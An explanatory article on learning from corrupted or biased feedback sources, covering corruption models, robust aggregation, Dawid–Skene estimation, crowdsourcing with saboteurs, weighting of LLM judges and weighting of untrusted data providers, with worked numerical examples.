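# Learning from corrupted feedback sources under different corruption models

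## What a corrupted feedback source is and how corruption is modelled

Learning from corrupted feedback means finding good actions when some of the reports about them are wrong. A learner (usually a computer program that makes the same kind of choice many times) takes an action, several feedback sources report how good it was, and the learner uses their reports to choose better next time. A feedback source can be an annotator, a domain expert, a sensor or another program that scores actions. The learner should maximise the true reward, which it never observes directly.

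Statisticians have worked on versions of this problem since the 1960s. It has become more pressing because developers train language models on judgments from a mix of sources. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists annotators, experts, reward models and heuristics among them. An obvious remedy is to give each source a global trust weight, a single number that sets how much its reports count everywhere. Whether one number is enough depends on the corruption model, which is the assumption about which reports may be wrong, by how much, and who chooses the errors.

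### Reward, bias and noise

Suppose there are $M$ sources. In a given round the learner faces a situation $x$ and takes an action $a$. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, treat the report $y_m$ of source $m$ as a sum of three terms:

$$y_m = R^*(x,a) + \beta_m(x,a) + \eta_m$$

Here $R^*$ is the true reward, and $\beta_m$ is the bias of source $m$, a systematic error that repeats whenever the same situation and action recur. The last term, $\eta_m$, is noise, which varies from report to report and averages to zero.

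A small example shows why the split between bias and noise matters. Five sources score two answers to a question. Answer A has a true reward of 0.50 and answer B has 0.60, so B is better. Every report carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and if the noise follows a normal curve, one honest report on each answer puts the two in the wrong order more than a third of the time. Sources 4 and 5 also add 0.30 to every score they give A, perhaps because A flatters them. With enough reports, the average score from each source settles at these values:

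| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (true reward 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Answer B (true reward 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The noise in the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of reports, to about 0.009 after 100 reports from each source and about 0.0009 after 10,000 from each. The bias in the mean for A stays at 0.12. A learner that relies on the mean therefore becomes nearly certain, wrongly, that A is the better answer, and collecting more reports makes it more certain. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) calls corrupt reward a harder problem than noisy reward because the observed reward need not be an unbiased estimate of the true one.

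Bias does harm only when it differs between the actions the learner has to compare. If sources 4 and 5 added 0.30 to both answers, the two means would rise equally and B would stay ahead.

### Bandits, preferences and regret

Much of the theory uses a setting called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The learner has $K$ actions, or arms, each with its own unknown average reward $\mu_i$. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019), the learner picks one arm per round and sees only that arm's reward, which may be corrupted. Similarly, a website that recommends one restaurant to each visitor never finds out how the visitor would have liked the others. This partial feedback makes early errors hard to undo. A few false bad reviews can lead the learner to drop a good restaurant, and after that it gets no honest reviews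 to correct the mistake.

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a description of the situation, called the context, before each choice, and the best arm may depend on the context. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the situation is called a state, and each action affects both the immediate reward and the next state.

Sources often find it easier to compare two things than to score one. The Bradley–Terry model links such pairwise preferences to rewards by making the chance of preferring one option a logistic function of the reward difference:

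$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

The source has a 50% chance of preferring A to B when their rewards are equal, about 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and about 95% when it is higher by 3. Noise is the randomness in each answer, and bias is a shift in the probability. A source that should prefer A 73% of the time but does so only 60% of the time has a deviation of 0.13. Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing a learner could observe, as Shi and colleagues point out.

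Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, the total true reward it loses over a run compared with always choosing the best action. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $i_t$ is the arm chosen in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{i_t})$$

In the example above, a learner that settles on answer A loses 0.10 per round, so its regret is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000. This is linear regret, and the average loss per round never falls. Regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ is sublinear. It would be about 32 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, when the average loss per round would be 0.001 and still falling.

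### Means, medians and the breakdown point

The table also shows that the choice of aggregate matters. The median of the five long-run scores for A is 0.50, the correct value, because the three honest sources outnumber the two biased ones. If source 3 were biased in the same way, the median would rise to 0.80, further from the correct value than the mean, which would be 0.68.

The mean has a well-known weakness when reports can take any value. As Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, observes, an adversary who moves a single data point far enough can make its error as large as they like. The breakdown point turns this into a number. In the version by Donoho and Huber, which *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) sets out, one starts from a sample $X$ of $h$ good observations and adds $n-h$ arbitrary values $Y$, so that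 the corrupted share is $\varepsilon = (n-h)/n$. The breakdown point of an estimator $T$ is the smallest share that can carry its answer beyond any bound:

$$\varepsilon^*(X,T) = \inf\Big\{\varepsilon : \sup_Y |T(X\cup Y) - T(X)| = \infty\Big\}$$

With $N$ good observations, the breakdown point of the mean is $1/(N+1)$, because adding one bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) states that this is the highest possible among equivariant estimators, roughly those whose output shifts with the data. The restriction excludes trivial estimators, such as one that always returns 0.5 and so never breaks down.

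A breakdown point marks only total failure, so corruption below it can still bias an estimate. If an adversary moves 20% of raw, noisy reports to the top of the scale, the median of all reports falls at the 62.5th percentile of the honest ones. With normal noise, that is about a third of a standard deviation too high, and more data will not reduce the error. Kamath gives the general form for normally distributed data, in which the median's error has one part that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and another, proportional to the corrupted share, that does not shrink.

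The mean looks less fragile when scores must lie between 0 and 1, because corrupting a share $\alpha$ of the sources moves it by at most $\alpha$. But a shift of 0.12 was enough to reverse the order of the two answers.

### Five assumptions about the errors

The oldest of the common assumptions gives each source a fixed error rate. In the model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, every annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of the chances of each possible report for each possible truth:

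$$\pi^{m}_{jl} = P(\text{source } m \text{ reports } l \mid \text{the truth is } j)$$

One annotator might flag 10% of harmless messages as harmful and miss 30% of the harmful ones. These rates are unknown but the same for every message, so Ghasemi and Crowley describe reliability in this model as static.

A different approach bounds the number of bad sources and lets them do anything. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, suppose that each source supplies a whole dataset and that an adversary leaves only the datasets in some group $G$ untouched. With $M$ sources, the corrupted share is

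$$\alpha = \frac{M - |G|}{M}$$

and they require it to stay below one half. Huber's contamination model, the older relative of this one in statistics, applies the share to individual data points.

Bandit theorists more often bound the total size of the errors. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, write $r_t(a)$ for the reward that arm $a$ would honestly have given in round $t$ and $\tilde r_t(a)$ for the altered one, and require that

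$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a |\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)| \le C$$

The number $C$ is the corruption budget. Over 10,000 rounds, a budget of 100 allows either 100 rounds in which a reward of 1 becomes 0 or a shift of 0.01 in every round. Shi and colleagues apply the idea to preferences, giving each source its own budget for the summed gap between its preference probabilities and the ideal ones. Lykouris and colleagues compute regret from the altered rewards, whereas Gupta and colleagues use the true averages. Switching from altered to unaltered rewards changes the learner's total and any fixed arm's total by at most $C$ each, so regret changes by at most $2C$.

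Corruption may also depend on place. In the model of Everitt and colleagues the learner moves between states, and in each state $s$ a function $C_s$ turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ into the observed reward $\hat R(s)$:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)), \qquad C_s(r) = r \ \text{ in all but at most } q \text{ states}$$

(The symbol $C_s$ is unrelated to the budget $C$.) The error in a corrupt state can be any size, so a worthless state can yield the maximum observed reward on every visit.

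The remaining assumption keeps several sources and lets the bias of each depend on the context. Ghasemi and Crowley define the trust region of source $m$ as the set of contexts in which its bias stays within a tolerance $\epsilon$ for every action:

$$\mathcal{T}_m = \{x : \sup_a |\beta_m(x,a)| \le \epsilon\}$$

A source can then be accurate on arithmetic and badly biased on politics, and different sources can have different blind spots.

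A source can satisfy one of these assumptions and violate another. Consider a reviewer whose scores are accurate on 95% of questions and off by 0.5 on the other 5%, always on the same topic. Under a fixed error rate, this reviewer looks excellent. But the total error grows by 0.025 per round on average, reaching 250 after 10,000 rounds, and eventually exceeds any fixed budget. A bound on the share of bad sources doesn't help if every available reviewer has some such topic, because then no source is clean and $\alpha$ equals 1. Only contextual bias captures which topic the errors occur on. A global trust weight cannot, since any single value will be too high for the bad topic or too low for everything else.

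### What the adversary knows and when it moves

Most of these models include an adversary who chooses the errors. Sometimes the adversary is real, as when automated accounts search for a competitor's advertisement and deliberately do not click on it, an example from Lykouris and colleagues. Often the errors are accidental, as in their example of building work next door that makes a restaurant unpleasant for a few weeks. The adversary is then a way to reason about the worst case, because a guarantee that holds against the most damaging errors a model permits also holds against accidental errors of the same size, though it is pessimistic about them.

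When the data arrive all at once, corruption models differ mainly in whether the adversary sees the data before corrupting them. In Huber's model, the adversary adds bad points to the sample without looking at it. Kamath contrasts this with strong contamination, where the adversary inspects the whole sample and then replaces any points it chooses, up to the allowed share. Konstantinov and colleagues make a similar distinction for whole sources. Their fixed-set adversary controls a group of sources settled in advance, as when hackers have broken into certain computers, while their flexible-set adversary reads every dataset before choosing which ones to alter. Being able to choose the sources does harm even before any false data are added, because removing well-chosen honest sources skews the remaining data. Both the fixed-set and flexible-set adversaries may know the learner's algorithm.

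In a bandit, the adversary acts in every round, and it matters a great deal whether it acts before or after the learner draws an arm. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner first fixes the probability of choosing each arm. The adversary sees those probabilities, all past choices and the honest rewards of the current round, and alters the rewards. The learner then draws its arm. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), the adversary sees which arm the learner has drawn and then alters the one reward the learner is about to see.

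Suppose the adversary must lower each reward the learner sees from the best arm by 0.4 to make that arm look mediocre, and the learner tries it in 200 of 10,000 rounds. An adversary who sees each choice first needs a total corruption of 200 × 0.4 = 80. One who must commit before the learner chooses has to lower that arm's reward in every round, for a total of 10,000 × 0.4 = 4,000. Seeing the choice first also removes the protection the learner would otherwise get from choosing at random.

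The names for these adversaries vary between papers. Wang and colleagues call the adversary who commits before the draw "medium" and reserve "weak" for an oblivious adversary, which does not react to the learner. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) uses "weak" for the adversary who commits before the draw. Both papers call the adversary who moves last "strong".

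*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) describes the same difference in another way, by supposing that every adversary plans an error for each possible action before the learner chooses. For a strong adversary, only the error on the action the learner takes counts toward the budget, while for a weak one the largest planned error counts. The budget $C$ may therefore measure different things in different papers, so their figures are not directly comparable.

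Papers also differ in what the learner knows about the corruption. Di and Gu assume it knows the corruption budget in advance, which is a strong assumption when the errors come from strangers. Gupta and colleagues do not assume this, and Konstantinov and colleagues require a single learner that works for every corrupted share below one half.

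## Annotators with fixed error rates: estimating reliability from agreement

If every annotator has fixed error rates, a learner can estimate them without seeing any correct answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to do this for patient records, where clinicians may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true one. The difficulty is circular because a learner would need the true answers to count each clinician's mistakes, and would use the rate of each kind of mistake to infer the likely true answers.

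Expectation–maximisation (EM) gets around this by starting from a rough guess at the answers and alternating between two steps. Let $T_{ij}$ be the current probability that the truth for item $i$ is $j$. The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates how common each answer is, $\rho_j$, and each annotator's confusion matrix. The bracket below equals 1 if annotator $m$ reported $l$ on item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of items:

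$$\rho_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i T_{ij}, \qquad \pi^m_{jl} = \frac{\sum_i T_{ij}\,[y_{im}=l]}{\sum_i T_{ij}}$$

The expectation step then applies Bayes' rule with those estimates:

$$T_{ij} \propto \rho_j \prod_m \pi^m_{j,\,y_{im}}$$

### One round on a small table

Four annotators label five messages as harmful (1) or harmless (0). The first guess at the probability that a message is harmful is the share of annotators who flagged it.

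| Message | A | B | C | D | First guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The first guesses add up to 2.5 harmful messages and 2.5 harmless ones. A flagged messages 1, 2 and 5, which together count as 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.50 = 2.0 harmful messages and 1.0 harmless one. So A's estimated chance of flagging a message is 2.0/2.5 = 0.8 if it is harmful and 1.0/2.5 = 0.4 if it is harmless. B's estimates are the same. C and D each have an estimated 0.4 chance of flagging either kind of message, so their flags carry no information about whether a message is harmful.

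Message 5 began as a tie. With the new estimates, the harmful explanation scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1152 and the harmless one 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0288. This four-to-one ratio gives a probability of 0.80 that the message is harmful. A second round raises the probability to about 0.96, and further rounds push it towards 1, with A and B rated as perfect.

A and B gave identical answers on all five messages. Both could be excellent annotators, or one could be poor and the other could have copied. EM estimates low error rates for both because the model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently given the true label.

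### How much each vote should count

Suppose there are two possible answers, +1 and −1, equally common, and annotator $m$ is right with probability $p_m$ whichever is true. Each vote for +1 multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by $p_m/(1-p_m)$, and each vote for −1 divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(+1 \mid y)}{P(-1 \mid y)} = \sum_m y_m \ln\frac{p_m}{1-p_m}$$

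The best guess is the sign of this sum, a weighted vote in which each annotator's weight is the log-odds of being right. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that no other rule has a lower error rate when the accuracies are known, even if annotators skip some questions. Under this corruption model, one trust weight per annotator, the same for every question, is therefore enough.

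An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. Accuracies of 70% and 60% give weights of 0.85 and 0.41, and one who guesses at random between two labels gets 0. In a panel of the first three, the best annotator outweighs the other two combined, so the optimal rule is to always follow that annotator, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. An unweighted majority vote would be right only 83.4% of the time.

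When an annotator's error rate differs between harmful and harmless messages, their flags and passes need separate weights. In the table above, a flag from A adds ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 to the log-odds that a message is harmful, while a pass from A subtracts ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. These weights are still the same for every message.

### Accuracy from agreement alone

With two answers, the accuracies follow from a short calculation that needs no iteration. Let $a = 2p-1$, so that $a$ is 1 for a perfect annotator, 0 for a coin-flipper and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If $z$ is the true answer, the product $y_i z$ is +1 when annotator $i$ is right and −1 otherwise, and its average is $a_i$. Because $z^2 = 1$, the product of two annotators' answers is $y_i y_j = (y_i z)(y_j z)$. If their errors are independent, its average is

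$$c_{ij} = a_i a_j$$

The learner can measure $c_{ij}$ directly, since it is twice the share of questions on which the two annotators agree, minus one. Three annotators give three such equations, and dividing one into the product of the others leaves a single unknown:

$$a_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

For the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the values of $a$ are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Annotators 1 and 2 agree on 66% of questions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. So $c_{12} = 0.32$, $c_{13} = 0.16$ and $c_{23} = 0.08$, which gives $a_1^2 = 0.32 \times 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64$. The same formula with the indices rotated gives $a_2^2 = 0.16$ and $a_3^2 = 0.04$.

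The square root of 0.64 is either 0.8 or −0.8. Annotators with accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 would agree with one another exactly as often as this panel does, so the accuracies are not identifiable from agreement data alone, however much is collected. EM has the same problem, because swapping the two labels throughout and replacing every accuracy $p$ with $1-p$ leaves the likelihood unchanged. When started from the vote shares, EM normally converges to the solution that agrees with the majority.

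To choose a sign, Bonald and Combes assume that the values of $a$ have a positive sum and that at least three annotators do better or worse than chance. Because the first condition is on the sum, one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 can make up for two with accuracies of 0.4. When the first condition fails, the method gets every annotator's sign wrong, and the weighted vote favours the wrong answers.

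The estimate is also more sensitive to sampling error when annotators are weak. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of $c_{23}$ is about 0.03. If the measured value is one standard error too high, the estimated accuracy of annotator 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.84. If it is one standard error too low, the estimate of $a_1^2$ exceeds 1, which is impossible. For each annotator, Bonald and Combes use the pair of other annotators whose agreement is furthest from chance. They prove that the number of questions any method needs in the worst case grows roughly as the fourth power of $1/a$, where $a$ now stands for the typical strength of that pair. If both annotators in the pair have values of $a$ half as large, the learner needs about 16 times as many questions.

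### Crowds of workers who answer only a few questions

On a crowdsourcing market such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a buyer may never see the same worker twice. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, asked how many answers the buyer must pay for in order to reach a given error rate. They send each task to $\ell$ workers at random and give each worker $r$ tasks. If $A_{ij}$ is worker $j$'s answer to task $i$, written as +1 or −1, their algorithm repeats two updates:

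$$x_{i\to j} = \sum_{j' \ne j} A_{ij'}\, y_{j'\to i}, \qquad y_{j\to i} = \sum_{i' \ne i} A_{i'j}\, x_{i'\to j}$$

The sums run over the workers assigned to task $i$ and the tasks assigned to worker $j$. Here $x$ is a weighted vote on the task, and $y$ is a score for the worker that rises when the worker's answers match the votes on other tasks. Each sum leaves out the answer that links $i$ and $j$, so no worker's answer is evidence of its own reliability. The final answer to each task is the sign of a vote weighted by these scores.

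The guarantee depends on the quality of the crowd, which Karger and colleagues measure by $q$, the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over workers. If some workers are always right and the rest guess at random, $q$ is the share who are always right. Provided that workers are right more than half the time on average and that $q^2(\ell-1)(r-1) > 1$, the share of wrong answers, with many tasks and enough rounds, is at most about

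$$e^{-\ell q/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \Big(3 + \frac{1}{q(r-1)}\Big)\frac{q^2(\ell-1)(r-1)}{q^2(\ell-1)(r-1)-1}$$

The buyer therefore needs a number of answers per task proportional to $(1/q)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$. Karger and colleagues prove that no scheme can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it uses earlier answers to choose which tasks to assign next. Adapting helps little because the buyer cannot rehire the workers who turn out to be good.

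The constant is large, though. Suppose 30% of workers are always right and the rest guess. If $r$ equals $\ell$, the bound guarantees an error rate of 1% only with more than 90 answers per task. Someone who knew which workers were guessing would need 11, since they could err only when every worker on a task was guessing. The bound is mainly useful for showing how the error scales. In simulations with 1,000 tasks, far fewer than the proof requires, the error still fell exponentially.

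Behaviour changes when the condition on $q^2(\ell-1)(r-1)$ fails. With $q = 0.3$, five answers per task and five tasks per worker satisfy it, but four of each do not. When Karger and colleagues simulated crowds below the threshold, the error rose with each extra round, so the best policy was to stop after one, which amounts to a majority vote. They saw similar behaviour with EM. A buyer with so few answers from each worker is better off giving every answer equal weight.

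Karger and colleagues also suggest justifying the assumption that workers are mostly right by defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. The assumption then holds automatically, but a mistake that most workers share counts as the correct answer.

### Workers who lie

A worker who reliably gives the wrong answer is as informative as one who reliably gives the right answer. An accuracy of 10% gives a log-odds weight of −2.20, so the learner reverses that worker's vote. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) uses malicious workers' answers this way to improve accuracy.

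The reversal depends on most of the evidence favoring the correct answers. In a simulation in *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), up to 40 saboteurs joined a pool of 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts. A maximum-likelihood method and a Bayesian one kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool, although their results varied much more between runs as saboteurs were added. A weighted majority vote did worst of the five methods and became less accurate than an unweighted vote at about 30% saboteurs, so badly estimated weights can be worse than no weights.

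Saboteurs who coordinate also break the assumption of independent errors. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) first sorts annotators into an honest group and an adversarial one. It then runs a standard method such as Dawid and Skene's on the adversarial group alone and treats the result as a single annotator's answer in the final vote, so a hundred coordinated accounts would count as one. Agreement alone shows only that there are two groups, and identifying the honest one still requires an assumption or some known answers.

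### What shared errors do to the estimate

Annotators can share errors without intending to deceive, because they learned from the same guidelines or find the same cases confusing. Suppose annotators 2 and 3 in the earlier panel, which had accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, tend to make the same mistakes. Their individual accuracies and their agreement with annotator 1 stay the same, but they agree with each other on 74% of questions instead of 54%, which raises $c_{23}$ from 0.08 to 0.48.

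| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Annotator 1, the most accurate of the three, now has the lowest estimated accuracy. The log-odds weights from these estimates give annotator 2 more weight than the other two combined, so the weighted vote always matches annotator 2 and is right 70% of the time. An unweighted vote would be right about 75% of the time, and annotator 1 alone would be right 90%. More questions would reduce the uncertainty in the estimates without correcting the weights.

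Dependent errors can't be detected with only three annotators, because the false accuracies reproduce all three agreement rates exactly. A fourth annotator allows a check, because $c_{12}c_{13}/c_{23}$ and $c_{12}c_{14}/c_{24}$ should both equal $a_1^2$ if errors are independent. If the two ratios differ by more than sampling error, the errors are dependent. A match is weaker evidence of independence, because some patterns of shared error also leave the ratios equal.

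### Panels of model judges

Language models that judge answers are an obvious use for these methods, since developers can easily collect many verdicts but correct answers are harder to get. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) used 33 verifiers, models that score whether an answer is correct, to pick one answer from many attempts at each question. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weighting their scores, with weights fitted using all the correct labels, beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. The paper's method, Weaver, estimates the weights from the verifiers' pairwise agreement plus a small labelled sample.

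In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to do the same without labels. In the data from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight language model, had written 100 answers to each question. Each method chose one answer per question, and the table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

| Question set | Random choice | Dawid–Skene | Plain average | FUSE | At least one of 100 correct |
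|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 42.9 | 54.3 | 60.1 | 66.8 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3 | 52.4 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 75.3 |
| MATH500 | 78.0 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| MMLU | 82.6 | 84.8 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 91.4 | 92.0 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain average on all five sets, and again on all five when a smaller model wrote the answers. The gap ranged from about 5 to 20 points. Shared errors are a likely cause, because many verifiers' scores were strongly correlated even when only correct or only incorrect answers were compared. Dawid–Skene may also do worse because it works on discrete votes, which can lose information from verifiers that give graded scores.

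FUSE tries to reduce the dependence before it estimates any accuracies. It converts each verifier's scores into yes or no votes, searching for cut-offs that make the votes look as independent as possible. Its test extends the check with a fourth annotator to triples. For verifiers $i$, $j$ and $k$, it divides the covariance of all three votes by the covariance of $i$ and $j$. Under independence this ratio depends only on $k$, so any variation across pairs $i$ and $j$ signals shared errors. FUSE then estimates each verifier's error rates from the agreement among the votes, assuming that more than half of the verifiers beat chance. It uses those rates to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, and fits a weighted combination of the original scores to these estimates.

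This beat plain averaging in all ten settings, by between 0.4 and 8.7 points. With the larger model's answers, it came within 1.2 points of Weaver on every set, although Weaver had correct labels for 5% of the questions. The gain was small on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. FUSE chose a correct answer 54.3% of the time, against 52.1% for a random choice and 51.4% for the plain average. On 123 olympiad mathematics problems, FUSE and the plain average tied at 63.8%. The nine verifiers there had similar accuracies and only mildly correlated errors. In that case, log-odds weights are nearly equal, so estimating them gains little.

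Dawid–Skene did better in *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), where five judges from different model families rated summaries, dialogue and translations. Ahn measured how closely each method's combined scores matched human ratings in ranking the items, with 1 meaning a perfect match. On all 1,600 summaries, Dawid–Skene scored 0.555 and the plain average 0.521. On random samples of 50 summaries, Dawid–Skene was barely ahead, at 0.529 against 0.526, and on samples of 50 translations it was slightly behind.

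The number of error rates explains much of this. On a five-point scale, each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells, and 50 items leave most of them nearly empty. Ahn's alternative uses five numbers per judge: one for how sharply the judge's ratings respond to quality, and four for where the judge places the boundaries between ratings. Its score stayed at 0.550 on samples of 50 summaries.

Ahn also proposes predicting whether weighting will help by measuring how unevenly the judges agree with one another. Across 60 random panels, the weighting improved more on a plain average when agreement was more uneven. The measure does not show which judges should get more weight, since a judge who seldom agrees with the others may be the least accurate or the only one without their shared bias.

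## Datasets from untrusted providers: a fixed share of bad sources

Agreement methods such as Dawid and Skene's need several annotators to label the same items. A developer who gathers data from ten companies usually gets ten datasets with no items in common, so they can't measure agreement this way. They can still check whether any predictor would score well on one dataset and badly on another. In this section, we assume that a fixed share $\alpha$ of the sources are bad and may supply any data.

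### Weights from a trusted reference set

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, assume that the learner also has a small dataset it trusts. Let $\hat e_i(h)$ be the share of examples from source $i$ that a predictor $h$ gets wrong, and $\hat e_T(h)$ its share of errors on the trusted set. The discrepancy of source $i$ is the largest gap between the two over the set $H$ of predictors the learner can choose from:

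$$d_i = \max_{h \in H} |\hat e_i(h) - \hat e_T(h)|$$

With yes-or-no labels, finding this maximum is close to an ordinary training problem. The learner flips every label in one of the two datasets, merges the datasets and trains a predictor on the result. A predictor that fits the merged data well must agree with the original labels in one dataset and disagree with them in the other.

The learner then chooses a weight $w_i$ for each source by solving

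$$\min_{w} \ \sum_i w_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{n_i}}, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples from source $i$. The first term favors sources that resemble the trusted set. The second is smallest when weights are proportional to dataset size, which keeps sampling noise down. A very large $\lambda$ amounts to merging all the data, and a $\lambda$ near zero puts all the weight on the closest source. Konstantinov and Lampert pick $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the trusted set, and then train on the weighted errors.

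In the solution, each weight is proportional to $n_i(\nu - d_i)$ if $d_i$ is below a cutoff $\nu$, and is zero otherwise, with $\lambda$ setting the cutoff. For example, suppose there are ten sources with 1,000 examples each. The seven honest ones have a discrepancy of 0.05, all of it sampling noise, and the three bad ones have 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. With $\lambda = 17.5$ the cutoff is 0.25, so each honest source gets a weight of 0.125 and the bad ones get 0.094, 0.031 and 0. Lowering $\lambda$ to 4.2 moves the cutoff to 0.10, so only the honest sources get any weight.

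A similar cutoff appears when the learner knows how unreliable each data point is. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, suppose that point $i$ is corrupt with a known probability $\lambda_i$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ above). For estimating the mean of bounded data, they prove that the best achievable squared error is, up to constants and the scale of the data,

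$$\min_{t} \Big( \frac{1}{\text{number of points with } \lambda_i \le t} + t^2 \Big)$$

Suppose there are 1,000 points with a corruption rate of 1% and 100,000 with a rate of 10%. Using only the cleaner points gives 0.0011 and using everything gives 0.0100, so the learner should throw away 99% of its data. If there are only 50 cleaner points, using them alone gives 0.0201, so the learner should keep everything.

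Because discrepancy is an average over a whole dataset, a source that is wrong on only one topic can go undetected by the weighting. If that topic makes up 5% of the source's examples, mislabelling them changes any predictor's error by at most 0.05, which is no more than the sampling noise in the example above.

### Tests on product reviews and animal pictures

Konstantinov and Lampert first tested the method on Amazon reviews of 957 products, classifying each review as positive or negative. For each product, the learner had 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the other products. The weighted method misclassified 28.9% of test reviews, compared with 30.1% when training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% when training on all the reviews combined. Nobody had tampered with these reviews, so the test measured how well the weights handle irrelevant data.

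In the second test they corrupted the data themselves. They split 30,000 animal pictures into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as the trusted set and damaged up to 59 of the others. They used six kinds of damage, including shuffled labels, blurred images and swapped colours. The learner had to predict 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black, which gives 510 combinations of attribute and damage. The table shows the number of combinations in which the weighted method clearly beat each alternative, meaning that its average error over 100 runs was lower by more than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations.

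| Corrupt sources, out of 59 | Beat the trusted set alone | Beat merging all data | Beat a median of 60 separately trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 115 | 179 |
| 30 | 487 | 370 | 432 |
| 50 | 442 | 468 | 502 |
| 59 | 0 | 484 | 497 |

The weighted method never did clearly worse than any of these three. The median method, which took the middle value of each model coefficient, did badly once most sources were corrupt, as expected from its breakdown point. The weighted method still worked because it could use the trusted set to identify good sources, even when there were few of them. When all 59 sources were corrupt, it did about as well as training on the trusted set alone, which was the best option available.

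These sources did not try to evade the test, but an adversary who knew the method could choose the most harmful data that still has a low discrepancy.

Sometimes a learner has no trusted labels but has other observations related to the truth. *Data Reliability Scoring* (2025) proposes a score based on the joint distribution of a source's reports and these observations. Suppose half of all messages are harmful, and user complaints match the true label 80% of the time. If the source reports honestly, the joint probability table of reports and complaints has a determinant of 0.15. The determinant falls to 0.075 if the source flips a quarter of its labels at random, and to zero if it labels at random. If the source flips every label, the determinant is −0.15, which has the same magnitude as for an honest source, so the learner still needs some reason to think that reports are mostly right.

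### Comparing the sources with one another

Konstantinov and colleagues dropped the trusted set and assumed that fewer than half of the sources are bad. Their learner computes the discrepancy between every pair of datasets and keeps a dataset only if it is close to at least half of the others. It then merges these datasets and trains on them as usual.

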